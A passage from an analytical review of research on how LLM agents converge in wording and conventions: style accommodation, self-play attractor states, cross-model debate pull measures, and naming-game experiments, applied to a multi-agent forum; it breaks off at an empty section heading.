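ChatGPT adapted its function words to its users' about twice as much as they adapted theirs to it, and its nouns three times as much. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages that Blevins studied. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models match their context less than base models, but the two findings rely on different measures. A model's general habits lowered its score on the earlier measure, whereas the coordination measure subtracts them.

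The noun score probably overstates ChatGPT's accommodation. Someone who asks for a story about a dog will get a reply containing "story" or "dog", because the task requires it. ChatGPT's replies also tend to be long, which gives each noun more chances to appear. Function words depend less on the task, and the effect is much smaller for them.

Blevins found no consistent rise or fall in the scores over a conversation. Speakers can still grow more similar when the scores are flat, because a speaker who shifts a little at every turn may keep the earlier shifts.

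### Shared words without accommodation

Two experiments with pairs of GPT-5 agents led to different conclusions about whether shared wording comes from the conversation. Both used a game in which one player describes a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other has to pick it out. Human pairs start with long descriptions and soon settle on a short label, such as "the ice skater".

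In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe the same ten figures over five rounds. GPT-5 pairs chose the correct figure 56% of the time in the first round and 99% by the fourth. By the end, the word overlap between their successive descriptions of a figure was about twice that of human pairs. Yet the GPT-5 messages shortened only from 58 words to 56, while people's fell from 20 to 6. Jones and colleagues argue that the poor start shows the two copies did not already understand each other, so they must have built their shared wording during the game.

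*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) added a control that the other experiment lacked. It compared descriptions of the same figure, given at a similar stage, by players who had never played together. The overlap in people's wording depended on whether they had played together, but GPT-5 agents' wording overlapped almost completely either way, so their shared words came from the model and the task.

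The results can be reconciled. Wang and colleagues chose the GPT-5 settings that did best at the game, and their agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, so the players had little left to learn. Jones and colleagues' agents had more to learn. They also reused a description more closely when it had led to a correct choice, which suggests that they drew on the history of the game. But without a comparison between strangers, the high overlap itself is not evidence of accommodation.

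Neither experiment paired different model families. The closest case paired people with GPT-5, and their word overlap reached only 0.30, compared with 0.43 between people. Instructing GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions made the message lengths similar, but the overlap remained lower than between people. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and GPT-5 interpret the figures differently. Model families that describe things differently might also find it harder to settle on shared words.

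### Two models that end in repetition

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) did pair different families, connecting Mistral Nemo, from Mistral AI and Nvidia, to Meta's Llama 2 13B. Both were base models and received no instructions. Mistral continued an opening sentence, Llama continued Mistral's text, and so on for 25 turns each. Each model saw only the other's latest output, of at most 50 tokens. The 50 openings came from novels, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers and GPT-4o.

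In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models eventually repeated the same or similar text. One of these began with the atmosphere of train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended with a list of sentences about liking to go to the local bank, the local library and the local post office. The other 15 did not loop, though some drifted off topic or switched to computer code.

Maiti and colleagues call this convergence, and each model did literally take on the other's words. But a model can also fall into repetition without a partner. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave a Pythia model the beginnings of 16,000 sentences written by people, and it began repeating itself after 82% of them. That rate is not directly comparable to Maiti and colleagues' results, because Pythia always output the most probable next token, which encourages loops, while they sampled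 tokens with some randomness.

Mahaut and Franzon also found that a loop can involve two processes. When Pythia started repeating itself spontaneously, its confidence was high from the beginning, and many attention heads each contributed a little. When the researchers supplied text that already contained a repetition, its confidence started low and rose with each cycle. After about two cycles of a spontaneous loop, some of the heads active in the supplied repetitions also became active. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a related dispute over whether loops come from repetitive training text or from copying circuits. The two explanations are compatible, since repetition in the training text affects how those circuits develop.

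In the Mistral and Llama conversations, one model most likely broke down into repetition and the other copied it. The copying is a crude form of accommodation, but the phrases they settled on were not typical of either family. Pairing each model with a copy of itself would show whether mixing families made any difference, but Maiti and colleagues did not do this.

Repetition was much rarer when Kandra and colleagues' GPT-4o agents talked to each other, affecting 12 of the 136 conversations in their first set and 14 of the 520 in their second. Those agents had personas, a topic and the full conversation to read. Moltbook agents work in conditions closer to those, so they probably seldom fall into loops like those of the base models, unless an operator has set up a bot to post the same thing repeatedly.

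### What a public thread adds

All of these conversations had two parties. In a Moltbook thread, an agent may read a post and comments by several authors, and it is unclear whose style it would move towards. Mehlman, Zareno and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in people in *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent*, which recorded groups talking with a digital agent. People adapted to each other from moment to moment, but they adapted little to the agent, and lasting adaptation over the session was limited. For a model, repetition may matter more than who is speaking. If five commenters have each used "molt" once, copying circuits have five instances in the input to copy from instead of one.

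Accommodation is also hard to measure in Moltbook comments. A short comment contains few function words, and most comments answer a post directly, so two agents seldom exchange enough turns for a reliable score. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee left out pairs with fewer than ten relevant replies. A researcher could instead pool all the replies on the forum, but that can produce a positive score even when no agent has adjusted. For example, suppose two submolts are equally busy, and 80% of posts and replies in one contain a negation, compared with 20% in the other, whatever came before. Half of all replies then contain a negation, but the figure rises to 68% among replies to posts with a negation, because most of those posts come from the first submolt. The pooled score is the difference, 0.18, which is well above ChatGPT's 0.068 for function words but reflects only where the agents post. To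 avoid this error, a researcher needs a separate baseline for each submolt, and ideally for each agent.

Agents also have to repeat some words to discuss them. An agent that rejects the idea of molting will probably write "molt" to say so, and it may quote a whole sentence from the post. A researcher can remove quoted passages before counting, but the disputed term will remain in the agent's own sentences. If the agent later writes "molt" in a thread where no one else has used it, that is better evidence that it has adopted the word. Moltbook's long-standing agents have not grown more alike over time, so much of the vocabulary they borrow within a thread may not carry over to others.

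## How two models of different families pull each other

The conversations between Mistral and Llama were not compared with conversations between each model and a copy of itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) makes that comparison in a controlled experiment where models debate copies of themselves (self-play) and other models (mixed-play). The difference between self-play and mixed-play shows how much a partner changes what a model writes, and which model in a pair changes more.

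### What a model does with a copy of itself

Two copies of a model that talk for long enough often drift to the same kind of ending, whatever they started with. Researchers call such an ending an attractor. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, a report on its testing, in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times in each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

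When copies of Claude could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual material appeared. Claude also entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role.

Anthropic did not train Claude to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes it to a small bias that grows with repetition, much as a picture repeatedly copied by AI becomes a caricature. If Claude leans slightly towards warm, reflective talk, each reply gives the other copy slightly warmer text to answer.

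Later Claude models end up on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of a test in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic in 200 self-play conversations per model. For Sonnet 4 it was consciousness (about 72%), for Opus 4.6 whether its talk was a performance (46%), and for Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (50%). Mythos Preview mostly discussed uncertainty, according to the companion page *Section 7*, and 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of commentary on the conversation.

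Conversations between copies of other developers' models also tend to end in characteristic ways. The February 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 kept designing frameworks and procedures, and an instruction forbidding this only delayed it. When the prompt was about climbing, two copies ended up repeating a line about gym grades to each other. OLMo had no single characteristic ending.

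Models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports on five 60-message self-play conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached spiritual or purely symbolic exchanges within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations, including its own, so the exact boundary between the two groups is uncertain. Still, a Gemini agent that starts writing about cosmic unity in a thread with Claude may not have picked it up from Claude.

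### The debate experiment

Ko and Geiping chose 20 topics, including tuition-free college, the death penalty, zoos and Pokémon GO. In each debate, they gave one model reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it. They told each model that it "intrinsically" believed its side and was in "a vibrant online discussion forum". After a neutral opening message, each debate ran for 20 turns.

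The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 9B, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Opus ran only in 10-turn self-play, to save money. The main mixed-play results use seven model names, with one each for Gemini and Qwen.

A model's self-play endpoint is its final reply in self-play. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average vector for its topic, so that a debate about zoos and one about taxes could be compared by manner rather than subject.

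This works as a baseline only if each model ends somewhere recognisable. Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score that exceeds one for every model, but the score would be at least one even if two models ended in exactly the same place. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and that average always equals the squared distance between the two centres plus both spreads.

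A standard clustering score, which runs from −1 to 1, is more informative. Grouping the endpoints by model in a two-dimensional projection gave a score of 0.066. Shuffling the model labels almost never produced a score that high, so the models do end in different places, but a score this close to 0 means the groups overlap a lot.

In the transcripts, two copies of Claude Haiku discussing New Year's resolutions began to comment on their own conversational loop and tried to interrupt it, while copies of Claude Opus moved towards symbolic reflection. Copies of GPT-4o mini praised each other's commitment, and copies of Nemotron repeated emphatic slogans word for word. When Ko and Geiping removed the assigned sides and called both copies "discussants", the models still differed from one another in much the same way.

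### Four measures and one worked pair

For two models A and B on one topic, s_A and s_B are their self-play endpoints, and m_A and m_B are their final replies when they debate each other. The cosine formula uses the same notation.

Pair contraction is the share of the original distance that disappears when the models meet:

C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

Partnerward pull is how far A has moved along the straight line from its own endpoint to B's:

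α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A pull of 0 means no movement along that line, and 1 means A has moved all the way to B's usual ending. Dominance compares the two pulls, and is positive when B moved more than A:

Δ(A over B) = α_B − α_A

Off-axis drift is the part of A's movement that goes sideways, away from the line, as a fraction of the line's length:

δ_A = |(m_A − s_A) − α_A (s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|

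In an invented example, Claude's self-play endpoint is at (0, 0) and GPT's is at (10, 0). After they debate each other, Claude ends at (2, 6) and GPT at (5, 2). Claude has moved 2 of the 10 units towards GPT, a pull of 0.2, and GPT has moved 5 units towards Claude, a pull of 0.5. Claude's dominance is the difference, 0.3. Claude's off-axis drift is 0.6 and GPT's is 0.2. The two replies are 3 units apart horizontally and 4 vertically, so the distance between them has shrunk from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50%.

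Two models can each move a long way towards the other's usual ending and still finish far apart. If GPT had ended at (5, −2) instead, on the other side of the line, both pulls and the dominance would be the same, but the replies would be about 8.5 squares apart and the contraction would be only 15%.

### How far the models moved

Mean contraction over 17 pairings was 23.6%, so models in mixed-play usually ended closer together but remained distinct. The pairing of two OpenAI models had the highest contraction. Without it, the mean for models from different developers is 20.8%. Grok and Qwen were paired twice, with similar results.

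The table shows nine of the pairings. The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, which Ko and Geiping calculated by resampling the topics 2,000 times.

| Pair | Contraction | Model that pulled harder | Its dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% (63.5 to 72.2) | GPT-4o mini | 0.364 (0.209 to 0.514) |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% (45.6 to 58.4) | GPT-4o mini | 0.245 (0.064 to 0.431) |
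| Nemotron and Gemini Flash | 39.6% (26.8 to 52.6) | Unclear | Gemini 0.157 (−0.015 to 0.322) |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% (29.4 to 42.7) | Claude Haiku | 0.484 (0.365 to 0.603) |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32.2% (26.4 to 37.9) | Claude Haiku | 0.507 (0.451 to 0.570) |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% (22.2 to 31.6) | Unclear | Claude 0.042 (−0.089 to 0.180) |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% (−5.5 to 16.8) | Claude Haiku | 0.538 (0.432 to 0.639) |
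| Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku | 2.3% (−5.9 to 10.9) | Claude Haiku | 0.263 (0.139 to 0.399) |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% (−11.9 to 9.0) | Gemini Flash | 0.332 (0.215 to 0.437) |

The interval for contraction lies entirely above zero in 13 of the 17 pairings. Three of the four exceptions involve Grok. Claude Haiku's lead over Qwen is too small to distinguish from zero, although Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominated all its partners.

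Some of the contraction probably has little to do with either model's habits. The two mixed-play replies will tend to be closer because they come from the same conversation, where the models have been answering each other, while the two self-play endpoints come from separate conversations that may have ended on different parts of the topic. This makes Grok's results more striking, because it ended about as far from Gemini and Claude after debating them as it did in self-play.

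Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull across its partners, 0.266 (interval 0.235 to 0.298). Qwen 3.5 followed at 0.357, then GPT-4o mini (0.442), Grok (0.517), Gemini Flash (0.540) and Nemotron (0.588). GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665 (0.586 to 0.742), and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable. However, it debated only GPT-4o mini, so its score doesn't measure how it responds to another family.

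A positive pull is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Any final reply contains chance details that the model would not repeat in a second run. The partner's endpoint lacks those details too, so the formula counts their disappearance as a move towards the partner. A model that ignored its partner would still tend to score above zero. Running every self-play debate twice would show how large this effect is, but Ko and Geiping repeated only selected debates and did not use the repeats to correct the pull.

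The effect is larger for models whose endpoints vary more, which supports the finding about Claude. Claude Haiku's endpoints were about four times as spread out across topics as Gemini Flash's. If Claude's wording also varies more from run to run, chance should have made Claude look more movable than Gemini, but Gemini moved much further.

Off-axis drift was large, averaging 0.817 of the distance between the two self-play endpoints, but most of it was ordinary variation rather than something new the models created together. When Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play reply with the same model's self-play endpoint from another topic, the drift was still 0.752. The excess of 0.065 is statistically reliable but small. It was largest for Gemini Flash, at 0.190, and absent for Claude Haiku.

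The order of averaging also affects the results. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before measuring, mean contraction rose to 44.0%, and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They therefore rely on measurements within each topic, which is safer.

### Habits that pass from one model to another

A vector shows that a model moved but not what changed in its writing. Ko and Geiping therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each reply for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). They define the transfer of a trait from A to B as B's average score when it debates A minus B's average score in self-play.

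Claude Haiku had the most meta-commentary in self-play, and its partners' meta-commentary scores rose by an average of 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. No other model raised its partners' scores by more than 0.035. Flattery rose most in the partners of Gemini Flash Lite (0.116), Qwen (0.097) and GPT-4o mini (0.080), the three models that flattered most in self-play. Claude Haiku's partners also began to mention being an AI, use bold type and write about ending the conversation.

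In a debate between Claude and Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, Claude asked whether they had tested their agreement or only reinforced it. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to discuss the conversation too, but in its own flattering style. A model can therefore pick up another model's habit and still show its own in the same reply.

Some of these transfers may just be answers to what the partner wrote, since a reply to a remark about the conversation will usually be about the conversation too. Other changes are clearly reactions. For example, Grok's partners scored 0.278 lower on agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, perhaps because Grok gave them more to disagree with. The use of bold type by Claude's partners is better evidence of copying, because they didn't need it to respond to Claude's arguments.

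Part of the change over a debate happens regardless of the partner. Between the first and last three turns, average agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688, while hedging fell from 0.387 to 0.098. Word overlap between consecutive turns generally rose too, settling at roughly 0.67 to 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron, but reaching only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Similarity of meaning stayed flat or fell, so models can reuse more of the same words without their content becoming more alike.

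### Positions move differently

After every turn, Ko and Geiping also gave each model the whole debate and asked it to rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When models with no assigned side talked to copies of themselves, their ratings settled at different levels. Grok stayed relatively supportive of the proposals, while Claude Haiku's ratings stayed below the neutral 3.

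In mixed play, Gemini, GPT and Qwen generally moved towards neutral from whichever side they had been assigned. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

The vectors do not show these differences. Ko and Geiping report that Grok's replies as supporter and as opposer became close together while the stated positions stayed apart. When Gemini's and GPT's replies were close together, their positions were also softer. A Claude agent and a Grok agent could therefore come to sound alike in a thread and still disagree about its subject, and a GPT agent could give up its position while keeping its usual way of writing.

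It is less clear that the partner caused the changes of position. A GPT model told to oppose free college may support it by default, and it may drift back to that view as 20 turns of text accumulate after the instruction. For traits, Ko and Geiping subtract what the model does in self-play, but they report no such score for stance.

That subtraction would matter because talking to a copy of itself can also change a model's stated views. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave six models a survey of beliefs about the world, with and without a finished self-play conversation in the input. With the conversation included, the models endorsed the view that nature is conscious more often and mechanistic explanations less often. The full conversation changed more answers than its opening instructions alone. If a Claude agent expressed such views after a long exchange with GPT, it might have done the same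 after talking to another copy of Claude.

### From a debate to a forum thread

Ko and Geiping checked their contraction results with a second embedding model, and the pairings came out in broadly the same order, but Grok and Gemini Flash now moved apart, with a contraction of −13.4% and an interval entirely below zero. They report no such check for dominance, so the ranking of which model pulls harder depends on one embedding model. The trait scores also depend on a single judge, which is an OpenAI model.

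Most of the models were small, cheap versions. Claude Opus 4.5, the clearest exception, never debated another model, so it is unclear whether larger Claude models share Claude Haiku's resistance. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed different habits in self-play, so they might pull a partner in different directions.

Unlike in a forum, the models are assigned sides, so they begin by disagreeing and their positions have plenty of room to soften. Ko and Geiping tried debates without sides only in self-play. The February post includes one open-ended conversation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok. The two models invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote vows to honour it. Claude then remarked that they were stuck in a pattern, Grok agreed, and they finished by repeating the same symbols. Claude's remark fits its family's habit of commenting on the conversation, but one transcript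 is not enough to tell which model led the other.

A commenter on that post compressed the conversation files as a rough test of repetition. The files from six mixed pairs shrank by a factor of 3 to 4, and nearly all the self-play files by 9 or more. Mixing families may therefore help keep models from repeating themselves, though the files may have held different numbers of conversations, which would also affect compression.

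Conversation length also matters, because each model's characteristic ending took many turns to develop, whereas a Moltbook agent usually reads one post, comments on it and leaves. In the post's simulated Moltbook thread, Claude agents did talk about a cosmos becoming aware of itself, but only after about 20 turns. A thread can also contain several families at once, and the pull measured between two speakers does not predict which family would prevail among many.

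The largest gap is that none of the 20 topics was about AI consciousness or rights, which Moltbook agents often discuss. Several families already tend towards similar language on those subjects in self-play, so their endpoints may be close together before they meet. Chance variation would then make up more of any pull between them. Separating influence from shared habit would require repeating the experiment with questions about AI's own nature and running self-play several times for each model.

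## Which model's usage prevails in a mixed population

A forum has many speakers, and agents from one family may write far more than agents from another, unlike in a debate between two models, where each writes half of the text. Researchers use naming games to find out which word survives in a group. In these games, agents meet in pairs and each picks a word. The experiments are controlled and the models are known, but most experiments put only one model in each group.

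### How a group settles on a name

The dispute over data leakage is about an experiment that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) describe in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. A typical group had 24 agents, which chose from ten letters and remembered their last five meetings. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all agreed on a letter within 15 rounds, while Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly as the smaller groups.

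Ashery and colleagues traced how collective bias, their term for a group's preference for certain letters, develops among initially unbiased agents in a game with two letters, M and Q. Agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after matching their partner and switched 97.3% of the time after failing to match, and neither habit favours a letter. By the third meeting, however, the agents treated the letters differently. They chose M 84.8% of the time after one particular sequence of two mismatches, but chose Q only 45.1% of the time after the same sequence with the letters swapped. A difference like this makes one letter more common, so agents match on it more often and use it even more.

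A word can become the usual term on a forum without anyone promoting it. If "molt" displaced "restart", the reason might be how models respond to a history containing both words, rather than which family introduced "molt".

Conventions can also form with very little negotiation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with open models and at first listed the ten names in the same order for every agent. Agents agreed quickly because they tended to favour the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long for seven of the eight models, and agents using the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting, so a shared order does not explain their result. A shared order may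 have a similar effect on Moltbook, where many agents see the same posts at the top of the feed.

### How large a stubborn minority must be

A committed minority is a set of agents that always use a rival word. If it is large enough, the rest of the group switches to that word. Estimates of the tipping point range from 10% to 40% of the group in theoretical models, and from 21% to 25% in an experiment with people.

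The range is much wider for language models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of committed agents needed to displace a convention at 2% to 67%, depending on the model. Ashery and colleagues also found that it takes more committed agents to displace a letter that usually wins when agents start with no convention than to displace its weaker rival.

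In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the tipping point for every pair of words in several sets, including names of emotions, for four open models. For one pair of emotion words, a committed minority of 3% could move a group of DeepSeek agents from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. In a third case, the group abandoned one word without any pressure, and no committed group of any size could restore it. In small groups, the tipping point also changed with the number of agents.

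A minority that cannot replace a word directly can sometimes do so in two steps. For example, a forum that resists changing "restart" to "molt" might accept "reset" first and then "molt". However, fewer than 10% of the two-step routes that Flint and colleagues examined needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

The percentage of Claude agents needed to impose Claude's vocabulary on a forum would therefore depend on the words and on which models the other agents ran on. Most forum agents also change their wording from one post to the next, so they are not committed in this sense. The closest match to a committed agent on Moltbook is a bot that keeps posting the same phrase.

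### Why the minority's position matters

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues instead gave each agent a fixed set of partners. They simulated groups of 10,000 agents, using the recorded probability that Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ (a Qwen model) or Microsoft's Phi-4 would make each choice given each possible memory. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five partners, while a few hubs had dozens.

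A committed minority needed a median of 3% of the agents if it occupied the hubs, 16% if its members were placed at random, and 35% if it occupied the least connected places. In a more even network, the figures were 6%, 13% and 15%. Much of the hubs' advantage probably comes from how often they speak, since the best-connected agents in the main simulations had about 12 times as many meetings as the least connected.

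The network's structure occasionally changed which word won. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won every run with 10,000 agents if any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of runs if each agent had only four fixed partners. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, though, the same word won most runs in every network.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in eight networks where each agent had exactly three partners. Tightly clustered networks kept more rival conventions than networks whose links were spread evenly. With a longer memory, the clustered networks settled into their divided state sooner, but the evenly linked ones settled more slowly. If Moltbook's submolts have little contact with each other, they could similarly keep different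 words for the same thing.

### Larger models win within one developer's line

Each of these groups ran on a single model, so they cannot show which model leads. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models within groups of 24 agents. In each group, eight agents ran on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one, all from the same model family. In the Claude group, these were Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5.

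Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. Its memory started as 20 copies of the label assigned to its model, a meaningless string such as "fmhja" for Opus, "hdsad" for Sonnet and "vokhg" for Haiku. A program then repeatedly picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker gave one label, and the listener added it to its memory and dropped the oldest entry. The speaker's memory stayed the same. The prompt did not ask the agents to agree or reward them for doing so. A trial lasted for up to 60 rounds of 24 meetings each.

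Minegishi and colleagues tested seven model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, with 108 trials per family. They use "family" more narrowly than usual, counting GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as two families. In all seven, the large model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. In Gemma 4, one of Google's open families, the large model's label won 78% of trials. "Large" is a loose term for the commercial models, whose sizes are secret, so Minegishi and colleagues ranked them by capability. However, their Gemini ranking follows release order, from 3.8 Flash down to 2.5 Flash.

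They also ran 48 trials in which two models competed over two labels, with 12 agents on each side and a memory of six labels. By chance, each side would be expected to win half of the trials.

| Contest | Trials won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 against Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B against Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B against Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

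A longer memory generally helped the larger open models. Qwen 2.5 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, beat the 14-billion-parameter version in 56% of trials with a memory of six labels and in 92% with a memory of 40. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 mini did not grow in the same way.

Because the agents exchanged only random strings, the larger model cannot have prevailed by arguing better, though it might in a real discussion.

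### Different families at equal size

Minegishi and colleagues ran one test across developers, using three open models of nearly the same size. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of the trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%, so none clearly dominated compared with the 33% expected by chance. Two of the three are Qwen models, so the test covers only two families in the usual sense, and it did not include GPT, Claude or Llama.

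A model's size may matter more to its influence than its benchmark scores. Minegishi and colleagues treat size and capability as much the same thing, but this test separates them. Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69.0% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, while even the 9B version of Qwen 3.5 scores 82.5%. If capability decided the outcome, the older Qwen should have lost clearly, but it did at least as well as the newer one.

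Mixed groups do not always reach agreement. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran groups of ten agents on small and medium-sized open models and rewarded them for matching. One group, which combined Qwen 2.5 with Yi and TinyLlama, models from other developers, repeatedly split by model family, with eight agents using "sol" and two using "vel".

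Under each of three pairing rules, Yi agents saw a different label from another family about a thousand times, so lack of contact was not the cause. They used that label in the next round only 1.5% to 3.0% of the time, and the other agents adopted Yi's labels in 0.4% to 5.7% of cases. Yi-only groups, however, agreed in all 18 settings under a rule that paired agents with different preferences. A group of Qwen and TinyLlama agents also agreed under most pairing rules.

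Each mixed group had only three runs per condition, so the exact adoption rates may not hold for other groups. Still, the experiment shows that two model families can interact often without either adopting the other's words, which a forum's comment counts would not reveal.

Saab and Abdallah also tested a rule that paired agents with similar preferences. Even when all ten agents had a partner in every round, none of the 27 mixed groups under this rule reached full agreement. Agents on a forum that mostly read posts by similar agents could stay divided in the same way.

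### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain the larger models' success with a quantity they call assertion strength, written w. It measures how far a model exaggerates the majority in its memory. For two labels, if m is the share of an agent's memory taken up by one label, the probability that the agent says that label is:

p = m + w · m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

An agent with w = 0 produces each label in proportion to its share of the agent's memory, so if a label fills 60% of memory, the agent produces it 60% of the time. With w = 2.52, the value fitted for the smallest Gemma model, the agent produces that same label 72% of the time. With w = 3.44, the value for the largest, it does so 77% of the time.

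Agents with a high w keep repeating their starting label while other labels slowly enter their memories. Agents with a low w become inconsistent sooner, so their label becomes less common. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at in-context learning, perhaps because of induction heads and similar circuits, but they did not examine the models' internals to check this.

Saab and Abdallah provide some independent support. They showed Qwen 2.5 models three past meetings in which one label had appeared twice and another once. The 32B model ranked the majority label first in 87.5% of tests, but the 14B model did so in only 7.5%, largely because it tended to favor the most recent label. However, the results did not vary consistently with model size. With random pairing and a memory of past meetings, groups of 7B agents and groups of 32B agents ended in agreement in all 18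 runs, while groups of 14B agents did so in six.

A high assertion strength makes a model favor whichever label is most common in its memory, even if it started with a different one. If the label it started with falls to 40% of its memory, the largest Gemma says it only 23% of the time, compared with 28% for the smallest. The experiment filled every agent's memory with its own label, where a high w helps that label most. An agent on a forum may instead open a thread where everyone else already says "molt", and by the same formula a large model would adopt the word more readily than a small one.

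### The share a label needs in order to spread

For the group as a whole, Minegishi and colleagues use the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type becomes more common when it does better than average. Let x_k be label k's share of everything the group says, and let w_k be the assertion strength of the model that introduced it. Then:

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²)

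The left side is how fast the label's share changes. One unit of time, τ, is the number of rounds it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. Inside the brackets, the first term is the label's pull, and the sum is the average pull of all the labels.

With two labels, call the first one's share x, so that the second one's is 1 − x. The average pull is w₁x² + w₂(1 − x)². Substituting this and taking out the common factor 1 − x gives:

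dx/dτ = x(1 − x)[w₁x − w₂(1 − x)]

As long as both labels are in use, x(1 − x) is positive. The first label therefore grows when w₁x is greater than w₂(1 − x), which means when:

x > w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)

If the two strengths are equal, the threshold is one half and the majority label wins. For the largest and smallest Gemma models, the threshold is 2.52 / (3.44 + 2.52), or about 0.42, so the large model's label can spread once it makes up about 42% of the talk. The small model's label needs about 58%. The same calculation gives much higher thresholds for the smallest Qwen models.

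| Line | Strength of largest model | Strength of smallest model | Share the smallest model's label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 2.52 | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 0.80 | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 0.22 | 93% |

These percentages only illustrate how the equation works. Nobody has measured such a threshold on a forum.

The equation also leaves out chance. If two labels start with equal shares, it predicts that the stronger model's label always wins. In the experiments, Gemma 4 31B beat the smallest model in about 70% of trials with a memory of six labels and in 90% with a memory of 20. The equation's predictions for each round correlated moderately with what happened, at 0.65 for Gemma and slightly less for the two Qwen lines. This test is lenient because Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same trials.

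A more basic problem is that the equation permanently ties a label's strength to the model that introduced it. But once large models start using a small model's label, they add their own strength to it. This happened in the 7% to 9% of trials that the small model's label won, and the equation described those trials badly. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version in which each agent's strength supports whatever label it is currently using. This version fitted those trials better but could no longer predict which label would win. If larger models adopt a small model's word early, it could therefore spread more easily than the threshold suggests.

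### Strength and volume

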